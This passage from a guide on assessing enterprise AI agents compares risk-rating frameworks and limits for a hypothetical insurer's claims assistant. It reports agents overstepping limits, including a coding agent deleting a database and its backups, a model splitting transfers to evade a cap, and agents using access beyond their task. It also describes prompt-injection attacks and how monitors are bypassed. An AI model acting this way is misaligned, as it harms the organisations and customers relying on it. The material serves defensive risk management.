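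The tester should also include a question that the records cannot answer, to see whether the investigator admits it. This matters especially if an AI model helps read the logs. In one experiment in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, the model Sonnet correctly answered a question about what an agent had retrieved in all 64 control cases. In 28 other cases, the researchers withheld a record needed to link the agent's citation to its source, and Sonnet made an unsupported assertion in 26 of them. The investigator should therefore have to point to a log entry for every finding, including those a model suggested.

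## Turning the answers into a risk rating

An organisation with dozens of AI assistants and a small security team cannot investigate them all equally. A risk rating helps the team decide which assistants to examine first and how much checking each one needs before it goes live. The assessor has to combine the answers about what data the assistant can reach, what it can do alone and what its records would show. Different ways of combining the same answers can produce different ratings.

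TrustX Agent Risk Classification places an assistant in one of three tiers after an assessor scores twelve of its properties. AgentRiskBOM calculates a score out of 100 from a machine-readable inventory. With GovTech Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, an organisation rates possible failures one at a time and produces a list of risks to deal with rather than one overall rating. The TrustX and GovTech methods are both abbreviated as ARC but have different authors.

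### TrustX Agent Risk Classification

Liu and colleagues published this method in July 2026. The assessor chooses one of the five autonomy levels, from operator to observer, and then scores twelve dimensions from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The scores determine the tier, which determines the recommended controls.

| Tier | Rule | Examples of recommended controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low | Every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5 | Documentation, audit logs |
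| 2, medium | The highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5 | Limits on the model's behaviour, an off-switch |
| 3, high | Any dimension scores 3, or the autonomy level is 5 | Validation by an outside party, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators |

Autonomy level 3 or 4 can also raise a borderline case from low to medium. A team of agents gets the highest tier among its members.

The average seems to matter in this rule, but it never changes the result. If every dimension scores 1, the average is 1. To reach an average of 1.5, at least one dimension has to score 2 or more, and that score already puts the assistant in the medium tier or above. Apart from the autonomy adjustment, the rule is therefore

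tier = highest of the twelve scores

It is also unclear when a case would be borderline, since no set of scores falls between the low and medium tiers.

Few assistants can get a low rating under this rule. Of the 3¹² = 531,441 possible sets of scores, only one leads to the low tier, 4,095 lead to the medium tier, and the other 99.2% lead to the high tier. Real assistants are not spread evenly over these combinations, but the paper's examples show the same tendency. Of seven typical kinds of agent, four are in the high tier, three in the medium tier and none in the low tier. Even a tool that only suggests code to a programmer is in the medium tier, although another table in the paper gives low as the expected tier for such tools.

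### Averaging or taking the highest score

Liu and colleagues use the highest score because an average could hide one dangerous property among many harmless ones. Their example is a decision support system, which gives people advice and leaves the decision to them. Its 17 points average 1.42, which would be low on its own. But it scores 3 for data sensitivity because some of these systems handle regulated medical or financial data, and that score puts it in the high tier.

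Averaging the scores would produce some misleading ratings. An assistant with full authority to make payments and a score of 1 on everything else would average 1.17, the same as the tool that suggests code. Averages also depend on how finely the properties are divided, since splitting one harmless property into two would lower the average without making the assistant safer.

Using the highest score has the opposite weakness, because it cannot distinguish between assistants that have at least one 3. In the paper's examples, self-directed agents total 28 points and decision support systems 17, but both belong to the top tier. Liu and colleagues expect the objection that their rule is too restrictive, and cite voice technology in Britain's National Health Service as a useful product with high-risk features. They reply that early warnings help developers build in protection. That is a good reason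 to flag every serious hazard, but a team that has flagged 40 assistants and can review only ten still needs a way to choose among them.

Under a rule based on the highest score, one wrong score can also change a system's tier. Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as systems that execute purchases and payments, but score them 1 for action authority. In their rubric, 1 means read-only or advisory, and full authority to execute transactions scores 3. Correcting this score raises the average only from 1.25 to 1.42, but it moves transaction agents from the medium to the high tier. The agents also score 1 for reversibility, which means fully reversible, although organisations often cannot recover a payment.

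Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective, and they report no test of whether two assessors would agree. An organisation could have two people score each assistant separately, then discuss every dimension on which only one of them gave a 3, since those are the disagreements that can change the tier.

The Responsible AI Institute, where the authors work, already includes the twelve dimensions in TrustX for Finance, a programme chaired by the head of responsible AI at the bank NatWest. Use by banks could show whether assessors find the method practical, but would not by itself show that the tiers are right.

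### Scoring the claims assistant

An assessor might score the claims assistant as follows.

| Dimension | What a score of 3 means | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Works alone with no real-time oversight | 2 | Clerks approve large payments, but other actions go ahead unless somebody intervenes |
| Decision scope | Makes decisions for the whole enterprise | 1 | Decides about individual claims |
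| Temporal coupling | Runs in continuous feedback loops | 2 | An email can lead to an edit, and the edit to a payment |
| Action authority | Has full authority to execute transactions | 3 | Pays up to €500 without approval |
| System reach | Reaches third-party systems or several domains | 2 | Uses several of the insurer's own systems |
| Blast radius | Can affect the whole enterprise or the public | 3 | Could expose thousands of customers' documents |
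| Persistence | Has long-term memory | 2 | Keeps earlier steps only during a session |
| Reversibility | Takes irreversible actions or sets off others | 3 | Nobody can reliably recall a medical report after it has been emailed |
| Control authority | Directs groups of agents | 1 | Directs no other agents |
| Data sensitivity | Handles regulated or especially valuable data | 3 | Can open 3,000 documents with medical data |
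| Aggregation risk | Combines data across sessions or draws inferences | 2 | Can combine several documents about one customer |
| Data egress paths | Can send data out through external paths or several tools | 3 | Can email any address |
| **Total** | | **27 out of 36** | |

The average is 2.25, and the five scores of 3 put the assistant in the top tier. A stricter assessor could reach 29 points, which would leave the tier unchanged. They could give autonomy a 3 because nobody watches the small payments as they happen, and aggregation a 3 because the assistant might infer an illness from several harmless documents.

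Now suppose the insurer removes the payment tool and all outside email. It also has a clerk confirm every edit, so that autonomy cannot keep the assistant in the top tier. Five scores fall:

| Dimension | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2 | 1 |
| Action authority | 3 | 2 |
| Blast radius | 3 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 3 | 2 |
| Data egress paths | 3 | 1 |
| **Total for all twelve dimensions** | **27** | **21** |

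The assistant can no longer pay a fraudster or email a medical report to a stranger. But it stays in the top tier because it can still open medical documents, which keeps its data sensitivity score at 3.

This result is partly reasonable. The assistant could still show a doctor's report to a clerk who isn't allowed to open it, so somebody should check its access carefully. But if the tier alone decided how much review a project needed, removing the assistant's two most dangerous powers wouldn't reduce the review, so the team that built it might keep them.

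Removing the medical documents might not change the tier either, because the claims database contains personal details, which data protection law also covers. An assessor who read "regulated data" broadly would give a 3 to almost any assistant that handles customer records.

The insurer can keep the tier and still reward improvements by reporting which dimensions score 3. The original assistant scores 3 on five dimensions, and the restricted one does so only on data sensitivity. This list is more useful than the total because it shows what danger remains. The insurer could also publish the ratings before and after each control, as New Zealand's Public Service Commission did for Copilot, and let low-cost changes count towards a shorter review.

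None of the twelve dimensions covers whether strangers can write text that the assistant reads. If the insurer stopped the claims assistant from reading outside emails, the total would remain 27, even though this would close the easiest route for prompt injection. The other two parts of the lethal trifecta have their own dimensions, but neither a total nor a highest score reflects the combination of all three, so an assessor should apply Meta's Rule of Two as a separate check.

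### AgentRiskBOM

AgentRiskBOM, which Dutta and Moharir published in June 2026, starts from an inventory file instead of an assessor's scores. The file has fixed fields for the assistant's tools, credentials, memory, approval rules and logs. Software reads them and calculates a score from six inputs:

- the autonomy level
- the risk tier of the most powerful tool
- the sensitivity of the data
- exposure to outside systems
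- how long memory lasts
- governance weakness

Governance weakness increases when high-risk tools have no approval gate, logging is missing, there is no emergency stop, nobody controls changes to the prompt, or credentials are too broad. The claims assistant has at least three of these problems: its email tool has no approval gate, its logs have gaps, and its account is too broad. Fixing any of them should lower the score even if the assistant keeps its access to the medical documents, so the AgentRiskBOM score can reflect an improvement that would leave a TrustX tier unchanged.

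The drawback of a single total is that a good score on one input can offset a bad score on another. The paper lists the six inputs but not their weights, so it is hard to tell how much extra logging would make up for a tool that can move money. Organisations using the method should look at the inputs as well as the total.

The software also uses fixed rules to suggest controls. For example, if an assistant communicates with outsiders, the software suggests requiring approval before the assistant sends anything and restricting it to a list of permitted internet domains. These suggestions are easier to act on than a score because the owner can see which of the assistant's powers led to each one.

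### What the tests of AgentRiskBOM showed

Dutta and Moharir applied the method to 13 open-source agents. Seven fell into what they call the high-risk quadrant, for agents with considerable autonomy and at least one very powerful tool. The scores indicated less risk, averaging 53.5 out of 100 across all 13 agents. Only AutoGPT, with 71.0, reached the "High" band, and none was in the "Critical" band above it or in the "Low" band.

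An organisation that reviewed every agent in the quadrant would therefore examine seven, while one that reviewed only the top two bands of the same inventory would examine one. The quadrant uses two of the six inputs, and moderate results on the other four can lower a powerful agent's score. The quadrant seems the safer guide to what to review first, because a tool that can delete a database can do harm even if its data is only modestly sensitive.

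The researchers then built a second scorer, which started from penalties and used different weights. The Spearman rank correlation between the two was 0.73. This measure is 1 if both scorers put the agents in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an agent's two ranks and n is the number of agents. For 13 agents, a correlation of 0.73 means that an agent typically moved by nearly three places when the scorer changed. The sample is also small. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 0.3 to 0.9, so agreement on a larger group of agents could be much weaker or somewhat stronger.

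Agreement on labels was worse. The two scorers gave the same label, such as "Moderate" or "Elevated", to only six of the 13 agents (46%). The main scorer placed 12 agents in those two middle bands. If the second scorer did much the same, they could agree on close to half the agents by chance. A rule such as "every agent rated High needs board approval" would then depend heavily on which scorer the organisation used.

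Dutta and Moharir conclude that human reviewers need to calibrate the labels and that the score should help people set priorities, not certify an agent as safe. Their results support that. An agent near the top of the ranking probably deserves attention before one near the bottom, but a difference of two or three places means little.

A more serious limit of the comparison is that both scorers used the same inventory. If it omitted a forgotten password, both would miss it and could agree perfectly on a wrong score. The paper also reports that AgentRiskBOM makes 100% of its modelled risk categories visible, compared with 10.5% for an ordinary list of software components. The researchers chose both the categories and the fields, so this result mainly confirms that the format contains what they designed it to contain.

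None of these checks tests whether high-scoring assistants have more incidents or costlier ones. To find out, researchers would need to score many assistants before deployment and follow them for a year or more. Organisations discover fewer incidents when their records are poor, so badly logged assistants might appear to be the safest. The researchers would therefore also need an independent way to find incidents, such as bank records or planted test attacks.

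### GovTech Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework

GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, has an approach closer to ordinary corporate risk management. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, set out the method, which works in five steps:

1. List the system's capabilities, such as making payments, running code or searching the internet.
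2. Look up the risks of each capability in a risk register, along with risks that come from the system's parts and design. The published draft has 46 entries.
3. Rate the impact and likelihood of each risk from 1 to 5.
4. Keep the risks that meet the organisation's threshold and apply the recommended controls to them.
5. Assess the residual risk, meaning what remains after the controls, and decide whether to accept it.

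GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* defines the scales. Each organisation should adjust them to its own circumstances.

| Score | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Loss above $1 million, or major irreversible harm to people | Almost certain, and requires only basic access |
| 4 | Loss of $100,000 to $1 million, or some reversible harm to people | Likely, and seen in comparable systems |
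| 3 | Loss of $10,000 to $100,000, or minor reversible harm | Possible under certain circumstances |
| 2 | Loss below $10,000, and no harm to people | Unlikely without special conditions or inside knowledge |
| 1 | Little or no consequence | Rare |

Suppose the insurer uses the same amounts in euros. The attack with ten payments a minute would cost €300,000 in an hour, which is an impact of 4. A daily cap of €20,000 would reduce the impact to 3. Even an attack that ran from Friday evening to Monday morning and reached the cap on all four calendar days would cost €80,000. The cap would therefore lower the insurer's impact score but leave the TrustX tier unchanged.

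| Risk | Rating now | Change | Rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant makes unauthorised payments | Impact 4, likelihood 4 | Daily cap of €20,000 | Impact 3, likelihood 4 |
| A hostile email causes a leak of medical data | Impact 5, likelihood 4 | One claim per session, and emails only to verified addresses on that claim | Impact 4, likelihood 2 |
| Investigators cannot reconstruct an incident | Impact 4, likelihood 5 | Records of retrieved documents and tool arguments, kept for 180 days | Impact 2, likelihood 2 |

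These ratings are judgements, and another assessor might choose different ones. The second risk is especially hard to rate because a leaked diagnosis can harm one customer permanently, but the scale combines irreversibility with major harm and has no obvious score for lasting harm to a single person.

Removing a tool altogether also reduces the assessed risk. GovTech Singapore's *Introducing the ARC Framework* explains that a capability exists only if the system has both the action and the tool or resource that enables it. Without a payment tool, the claims assistant would lose the capability for business transactions, and the two risks listed under it would be removed from the assessment. The assessor should first check that there is no other route to a payment, such as a claim status that triggers one automatically.

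### Thresholds and multiplied scores

The threshold determines which risks get further attention. For healthcare, finance and similar fields, GovTech suggests keeping every risk with an impact of at least 4, plus those that score at least 3 on both scales. Under this rule, the payment risk and the leak would stay on the insurer's list after the changes, and the missing records would drop off.

Thresholds can also make similar systems look very different. Khoo and colleagues apply the framework to two invented systems. For an assistant that researches topics online, 10 of 38 applicable risks remain after the threshold is applied. For one that builds web applications, 25 of 48 remain. The second system is more powerful, but its owner also has a lower threshold, so both contribute to the difference. The register in the published draft lists only 46 risks, fewer than the 48 in the second example,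 which suggests that the example and the register come from different versions.

Another GovTech page combines the scales in a different way. In GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers*, a worked example multiplies impact by likelihood and keeps scores above 9. Some risks pass one test but fail the other:

| Impact and likelihood | Product above 9 | Suggested rule for healthcare and finance |
|---|---|---|
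| Impact 5, likelihood 1 | Dropped, at 5 | Kept |
| Impact 3, likelihood 3 | Dropped, at exactly 9 | Kept |
| Impact 2, likelihood 5 | Kept, at 10 | Dropped |

Multiplying the scores is a poor choice because they are not quantities. From 2 upwards, each step on the impact scale raises the loss about tenfold, but moving from 4 to 5 raises the product by only a quarter. An insurer that multiplied its scores might spend time on frequent errors that cost a few hundred euros and ignore the permanent loss of its claims database because it is rare. Separate thresholds avoid this. The insurer should also record an estimate of the loss in euros next to the score where it can make one.

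Rating dozens of risks by hand also takes time. *ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee, 2025) describes a tool in which a language model reads a description of the system, or its code, and proposes scores for people to review. In a small pilot inside the researchers' organisation, participants rated the tool's accuracy at 4.4 out of 5 and said it cut the time by more than half, though one found that it had missed a capability. The accuracy rating reflects only users' opinions, because the researchers did not compare the tool's scores with incidents or a separate expert assessment. Reviewers who see a plausible score first may also accept it too readily, a tendency known as automation bias.

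Khoo and colleagues compare their framework with three others and state that theirs has had "no empirical evaluation yet". Its advantage over a single score, such as a total of 53, is that other people can challenge each rating. For example, someone who doubts that a hostile email is "likely" can dispute that one entry.

Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* is much simpler. It has seven yes-or-no questions on topics such as permissions, records, human control and tests for prompt injection. The answers sort safeguards into those already in place and those that need consideration, without a score. This is enough to start a discussion, but yes-or-no answers do not suit partial safeguards well. For example, one question covers both whether the assistant has its own identity and whether its credentials are narrow. The claims assistant has its own account but very broad access, so neither "yes"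 nor "no" would be accurate.

### Where auditability belongs in a rating

If the insurer deleted all of the claims assistant's logs, the assistant's TrustX score would still be 27, because TrustX includes audit logs in its recommended controls but not in its twelve scoring dimensions. In AgentRiskBOM, missing logs would increase governance weakness, and therefore the risk score, and would also lower a separate auditability score. GovTech's register treats missing records as a separate risk. Similarly, OWASP's scoring system for agents includes "Agent Untraceability" as one of ten core risks.

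There is a good argument for leaving records out of the main rating, because a log does not stop a payment or recall an email. If good logs lowered the rating, an organisation could make a dangerous assistant look safer by documenting its actions in detail, without protecting customers any better against a leak of their medical reports.

Records deserve some weight in the rating because they can reduce the damage. If somebody monitored the payment log and stopped the ten-a-minute attack after ten minutes instead of an hour, the loss would fall from €300,000 to €50,000. Records also help with recovery. With a list of retrieved documents, the insurer in the day-45 example could cut the number of medical documents it had to treat as exposed from 3,000 to three.

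These benefits depend on the kind of harm and on whether anyone uses the records. If the claims assistant emailed out 100 medical documents a minute, stopping it after ten minutes would protect 2,000 of the 3,000 documents, but 1,000 would already have been sent. If nobody read the log, it would protect none of them. An assessor should therefore lower an impact rating only on the basis of a detection time that the organisation has measured in a test, not because a log exists.

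Records also affect how far an assessor can trust the other answers. The insurer may believe that its assistant emails only customers and garages, but it cannot check this if the logs omit recipients' addresses. The assessor should therefore rate the assistant by what its account permits, which is email to any address. If the insurer later restricts the recipients and its records show that the restriction works, the assessor can lower the rating.

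GovTech's examples show why the importance of records depends on the assistant. Its assessment of a fact-checking system scores difficulty in reconstructing decisions at 2 for impact and 2 for likelihood, partly because users can check the final answers themselves. Khoo and colleagues give this risk similarly low scores for their online research assistant, although they list it twice, with an impact of 1 in one place and 2 in the other. Such low scores would be wrong for the claims assistant, because a customer cannot tell from a correctly paid claim whether the assistant also sent a medical report to somebody else.

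The most practical solution is to report the strength of the evidence next to the risk rating instead of mixing the two. The claims assistant would then be labelled "high risk, weak evidence". Weak evidence can justify a higher rating, because the assessor has to assume the worst about anything that nobody can check. Strong evidence should not lower the rating by itself, but it can confirm that a payment cap or a recipient list works. If two assistants have equally dangerous powers, the team should usually examine the one with weaker evidence first, since it may already have caused unnoticed harm.

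## Setting limits before deployment and reassessing after changes

Once the insurer's claims assistant has been labelled, for example, "high risk, weak evidence", someone still has to decide whether to refuse the deployment, narrow the assistant's access, add controls or accept the remaining risk.

The choice is easier once the assessor has worked out the worst thing the assistant could do on its own. *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide from OpenAI, which sells such assistants, calls this the "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome an agent can produce before it needs another, independent decision. For the claims assistant, one such outcome is emailing all 3,000 medical documents to a stranger, because it can send every email without a person's approval or a rule-based check.

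No insurer could reasonably accept that. The insurer should first narrow the assistant's access, because nobody has to supervise a power that the assistant lacks. It should then add controls for the powers that the job needs. If the worst outcome is still intolerable, the insurer should refuse to deploy the assistant. It can also prohibit a single action, such as changing customers' bank details, and allow the rest.

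The person who accepts the remaining risk should have the budget to pay for controls and the authority to switch the assistant off. Microsoft's *Pillar 3*, guidance on governing agents, lists the lack of an owner as a common failing because it slows audits and incident response.

### Limits from strongest to weakest

Some limits depend more than others on the model behaving well or on a person reacting in time. The order below is approximate, since a tight cap can protect more than a carelessly written allow-list.

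| Limit | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a tool or credential | Every use of it, whatever the model decides | The assistant finds another route to the same effect |
| Allow-list enforced outside the model | Payments, emails or commands that are not on the list | Harm through entries that are on the list |
| Caps per action and in total | Losses above the cap | Losses below it |
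| Short-lived credential for one task | Use after the task or on other systems | Misuse during the task |
| Sandbox | Damage to the surrounding computer and network | Anything its credentials allow in other systems |
| Emergency stop and rollback | Further harm, and some harm already done | Harm that is too fast to stop or impossible to reverse |

An accident in April 2026 shows why the table's last row is in that position. PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses, lost its live database and its backups in nine seconds. According to Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the coding assistant Cursor had access to the company's live systems at its cloud provider and deleted both with one request. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated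 summary, reports a 30-hour outage. The assistant could not have made the request without the credential that gave it access. Once it had made the request, nobody could have pressed an emergency stop within nine seconds, and backups are useless for rollback if the same credential can delete them.

Limits should cover the total as well as each action. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested two older open models in a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a rule against splitting payments. When asked to move $2,000 without tools, one model refused and cited the limit. With a payment tool, the same model made two transfers of $1,000. The claims assistant could split payments in the same way to get around its €500 limit, so the insurer also needs to cap the total for each claim.

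Short-lived credentials limit how long a mistake or theft can do harm. In OpenAI's description, a new task receives a token that records who started it and why. Software then exchanges this token for a narrower credential that works for one system and one kind of action.

OpenAI also notes that stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations. A token that another service already holds may keep working after the agent stops, and withdrawing a credential does not halt work in progress. *Options, Not Clicks* reports that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting assistants to tools, has no mechanism for revoking a permission. The insurer would have to build and test one in its own software.

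### Instructions to the model

The table omits instructions because they ask the model to behave well but can't stop it from misbehaving. Still, in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), adding an organisation's rules to the prompt cut violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%. The researchers withheld some facts that the models needed to apply the rules, so missing information caused some of the remaining violations. Newer models do better, but in *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 still had violation rates of about 13% to 15% with the policy in its prompt.

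An agent can also lose an instruction. Summer Yue, the safety researcher whose agent deleted emails from her real inbox, had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. Willison quotes her as explaining that the inbox was so large that the software compacted the conversation and lost the instruction. Fortune (2026) reports that the arrangement had worked for weeks in a test inbox. A mail account without permission to delete would have protected her messages in both inboxes.

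In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured the difference between telling a model the rules and enforcing them. Their system, also called NOMOS, uses a model once to turn a written policy into rules, and ordinary software then checks every tool call against them. They tested it with a small open model in two customer service simulations.

| Simulation | Rule-breaking changes, policy in the prompt only | Rule-breaking changes, with enforced rules |
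|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Retail | 30.8% | 6.9% |

The airline figure is 66.3% under a strict reading of when the agent had to ask for confirmation, and 36.8% under a looser one. The improvement is large under both readings.

Enforced rules can also be wrong, and software applies them anyway. NOMOS had to repair or reject 37% of the draft airline rules for structural faults. One draft rule required customers to identify themselves before any action, which also blocked the lookup needed to identify them. Another rule, from a development test, had no structural fault but blocked 95.9% of the calls to one tool in runs that had completed their task properly. The researchers found this by replaying the rule over recorded runs. The insurer could test its own rules this way, but only once it starts logging tool arguments.

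One NOMOS rule would suit the claims assistant well. In a banking simulation, it allowed payments only to people the user had named or had paid before. None of 288 attacked runs sent money to the attacker's account, though in eight of them the agent diverted a payment to another known payee. The rule also blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only in the bill itself. It would likewise block payment of an invoice from a new garage until a clerk registered the garage.

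A separate check is not always worth building. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that such checks added little where the tools already enforced their own rules. If the insurer's payment system can block payments to unregistered garages, the limit is best set there.

### RATION

Standing rules treat every task alike, so they have to be loose enough for the most demanding one. RATION, a system published in October 2026, sets limits for each task instead. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, most of whom work at the AI company Perplexity, describe it as follows:

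1. **Learn from past runs.** A model sorts earlier requests into a few categories. For each category, the software lists the tools that harmless runs used. It also records how many tool calls, how many changes or outside contacts, and how much text they needed, and sets each threshold at the 95th percentile.
2. **Read the new request.** A model picks the category and extracts any limits that the user stated, such as a recipient, a maximum amount per transfer or a maximum number of emails.
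3. **Check every tool call.** A monitor without a language model compares each proposed call, and the running totals, with these limits before the call goes ahead.
4. **Block or question.** The monitor blocks any call that breaks a stated limit or uses an unlisted tool. If a call would exceed a threshold learned from past runs, the monitor holds it and asks the agent to reconsider.

After each such question, the threshold rises by half, so the agent can continue if the work really is unusual:

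threshold after k questions = original threshold × 1.5ᵏ

If repair invoices normally needed no more than four changes, the limit would rise to about 30 after five questions. These thresholds therefore slow an agent down but don't cap what it can do, so the insurer would still need fixed caps on money.

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks with hidden hostile instructions.

| Benchmark | Successful attacks, without and with RATION | User's task completed during attacks | User's task completed without attacks |
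|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

The effect on useful work was small, and even the five-point drop on AgentDyn was within the margin of error. Another defence, which removed tools, cut the attack success rate on DTap to 11.2%, but the agent completed only 27.3% of users' tasks during attacks. Three defences that relied on prompt wording left that rate between 31% and 33%.

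Most of the protection came from the limits users set themselves. On AgentDyn, limits on single actions reduced the attack success rate from 53.7% to 22.4%, and limits on totals reduced it further to 9.1%. The lists of tools and the learned thresholds then reduced it to 1.4%.

This matters for the claims assistant because its clerks state few limits. A clerk might ask it to pay a repair invoice if the claim covers it, without specifying an account or amount. RATION's instructions forbid the model to invent restrictions, so the insurer would have to supply those limits from the claim and its list of registered garages.

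RATION also needs representative past runs. If a company's assistant has always read too many files, RATION will treat that as normal. Attackers who knew how RATION worked and could refine their text over many attempts succeeded in up to 15.7% of cases in DTap's telecom tasks. All these successes relied on altered tool descriptions, which RATION treats as trustworthy. In one, a false billing rule made the agent report a debt of $75.89 as $80. When the software restored the original descriptions before each run, the success rate fell to 1.2%.

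### Choosing permissions before the task starts

RATION checks an assistant that already holds its credentials. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes to withhold any credentials that the task does not need. The assistant would receive a permission only if it passed three tests:

- The user's department may have it.
- A separate model predicts from the request that the task needs it.
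- It does not complete a forbidden combination, such as reading a database and sending email outside the company.

An agent summarising one page of internal documentation for an engineer would have permission only to read documentation, so a hostile instruction on that page could not make it send an email.

Noyan has not yet tested this design. The paper mainly contributes a set of 600 invented requests from an invented company. A model labelled each request with the permissions it needs, and one reviewer checked 60 of them. After the reviewer had resolved the disagreements, the model's labels were right in 98.8% of decisions, and most of the errors withheld a permission that the task needed. This figure does not measure how often the finished system would leak data or interrupt work.

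In the exercise, 46 plausible requests needed a permission that the first version of the written policy did not allow the department to have, mostly because the policy left out ordinary work. After revisions, three such requests remained. An insurer that based its limits only on job descriptions would probably make similar mistakes.

Tasks that grow are harder to handle. A clerk's question about a repair invoice may turn out to involve an injury, and the assistant then also needs a medical report. OpenAI recommends pausing for a new decision when a task exceeds its original scope. Noyan also suggests an observe-only mode, in which the assistant keeps its old permissions while the software records every action the new limits would have blocked. The insurer could use this mode for two weeks to learn how often its limits would interrupt the clerks, but the limits would not protect anyone during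 that time.

### Procedures at Stanford and in OpenAI's guide

Stanford requires its staff to classify every AI system before deployment and to update the classification when the system's capabilities change. Staff classify each system by risk level and type of use, each of which has its own requirements.

| Classification | Examples of required oversight |
|---|---|
| Low risk | A checklist that the owner completes |
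| Moderate risk | Monitoring, accuracy tests and a way to refer cases to a person |
| High risk | Human oversight, an annual review and a tested kill switch |
| Personal assistant | A list of approved tools and training in handling data |
| Internal workflow | Narrow credentials, a sandbox, human review and full audit logs |
| Contact with outsiders | Disclosure that people are dealing with AI, filters on its output and a named person on call |

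Classifying systems by type of use draws attention to different dangers, which a single risk level cannot do. But each system has to go into one type, and the claims assistant fits two because it works on internal records under its own account and also emails customers. The insurer should apply the duties for both types.

Stanford also recommends human approval for all spending, deletions, outside communication and updates to official records. This would overload the insurer's two clerks, so fixed limits are better for routine cases.

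OpenAI's guide gives companies more freedom to decide which actions need approval. Its checklist includes keeping an inventory with an owner for each agent, ranking agents by potential impact and testing the safeguards with hostile text. Companies should also document how an agent could fail or be misused before expanding its reach. OpenAI benefits commercially if companies conclude that they can deploy agents safely, and the guide presents no measurements of how well its advice works. Some of the advice nevertheless limits what customers can do with OpenAI's products. For example, the guide says a model's review should never be the only protection against something that must not happen.

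In one of the guide's examples, an invoice agent finds that a software subscription is about to lapse and renews it. The supplier and the amount are both within its limits, but nobody authorized it to commit the company to a contract. An allow-list for the claims assistant should therefore specify the purpose of a payment as well as the payee.

### Authority drift

An approval covers the assistant as it was when it was assessed. Dutta and Moharir define authority drift as a change in what a deployed agent is able or permitted to do. It can happen even when the model and software stay the same, for example when someone adds a tool, broadens a credential or removes an approval step.

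Permissions can also become too broad when nobody changes them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes grants that remain in force after their original conditions have changed. If the insurer opened its fraud files to the assistant for a one-month audit and forgot to withdraw access, the assistant would still have it during every later task. An expiry date on each grant would prevent this.

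*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar term, "authorization drift", for a different problem, in which an agent oversteps its task within a single run because extra access seems useful. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for background. The most capable of 13 models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, without any attacker. The researchers built the tasks to tempt them, so the rates in ordinary work are probably lower. Still, a capable model may well use access that somebody adds "just in case".

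A regular review, such as Stanford's annual one, can come many months after a dangerous change. Certain events should therefore trigger a reassessment immediately.

| Change | Example at the insurer | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New or updated tool | The email tool can now upload files to a sharing site | Egress paths and allow-lists |
| Broader credential | An administrator adds the assistant's account to another group | Data reach, by signing in with the account |
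| Less approval | Clerks can now approve a garage permanently | Caps and the clerks' catch rate |
| New model or instructions | The supplier replaces the model | Resistance to hostile text, and ordinary mistakes |
| Different logging | An update stops recording tool arguments | The log, with known actions |
| New users or agents | A call-centre assistant starts sending it requests | Who can cause each action |

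Some of this checking can be automated. AgentRiskBOM, the inventory format that Dutta and Moharir also use for scoring, includes a program that compares two versions of an assistant's inventory. To test it, they made up to three random changes to each of 13 open-source agents' inventories, such as adding a tool, removing an approval gate or turning off logging. The program found all 33 changes and classified each one correctly.

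The program compared two structured files, and the researchers had entered every change in one of them, so a perfect result is less impressive than it sounds. The program is useful as a check before each release, when a developer updates the inventory and the program alerts a reviewer to any new permission, but it cannot detect changes that nobody declared.

In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same requests to 59 real tools eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools gave different responses although their version numbers had not changed. An inventory that recorded only names and versions would not have shown any of these changes, though a different response does not necessarily mean that a tool has more authority.

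The insurer could repeat this test with its own tools every week. The test would miss a tool that secretly copied data elsewhere while returning the usual response, so the insurer should also monitor outgoing connections. It could check permissions with a nightly script that signs in with the assistant's account and tries actions that should fail, such as opening a personnel file or sending a payment for an unregistered garage to a test account. If one succeeds, somebody has widened the assistant's authority, even if the inventory doesn't show the change.

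### The claims assistant, redesigned

The insurer could now replace the original design with this one:

| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | All 200,000 | Only those on the open claim that the asking clerk may read, and no medical documents for repair invoices |
| Incoming email | Read in the same session as private data | Read in a separate session without tools, which passes on only fixed values such as a claim number |
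| Outgoing email | Any address | Verified addresses on the claim, with a clerk's approval for medical documents |
| Edits | Any claim record | No changes to addresses, bank details or claim status |
| Small payments | Up to €500 each, with no daily cap | Registered garages only, with caps of €500 per claim, €2,000 per garage in any 30 days and €20,000 per day |
| Larger payments | Clerks approve all 400 a day | Software pays about 300 that match an approved repair estimate, and clerks check about 100 |
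| Logs | Prompts and tool names for 30 days | Document versions, tool arguments and approvals as well, for 180 days |

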